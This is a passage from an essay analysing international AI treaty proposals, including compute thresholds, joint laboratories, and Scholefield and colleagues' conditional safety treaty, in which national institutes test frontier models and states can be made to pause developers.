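The draft also leaves the most important institution, an agency that could change the limits, to later negotiations between the parties. The agency could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could safely build human-level AI, and it might become the only body in the world allowed to build it. The draft does not include the agency's voting rules, which would then matter as much as any definition of a frontier state.

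Other proposals create such an exception openly. Scholefield and colleagues describe Tolga Bilge's plan for a joint laboratory to develop models above 10^23 FLOP, with a complete ban above 2.5 × 10^25. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose a multinational consortium for work above 10^24 FLOP. Under either plan, states would compete over seats in the laboratory, access to its models and the location of its servers. An international laboratory might be more cautious than a company racing its competitors, but a system that nobody knew how to control would be just as dangerous there.

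Scholefield and colleagues allow no exemption of this kind in their own proposal, a conditional AI safety treaty. National AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and test every model above it. If the institutes found a model's risk unacceptable, the state responsible would have to make the developer pause. Any state could have a frontier model that passed the tests, and the same rules would ideally cover companies, governments and armed forces.

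Under this treaty, much would depend on who did the testing, and only some states have an institute. In March 2025, Scholefield and colleagues counted institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. China had no official one, although other researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together performed similar functions.

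The most thorough tests require access to a model's weights, and often security clearance, so an institute may be able to run them only on models from its own country, and institutes would have to accept one another's results. An American institute would judge American models, and each government would rely on its own officials' advice when deciding whether to stop its leading developer. State E might have to rely on one of the regional institutes that some researchers have proposed for countries without the expertise to test models. E would have reason to ask who appointed the staff, especially if their findings could stop its first frontier model.

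Trade restrictions could put further pressure on such a state. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives to join, and cite a proposal under which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. If the United States and China both adopted this rule, few countries could stay out. The treaty could make the rule fairer by giving every party a vote on the tests and a right to appeal the results.
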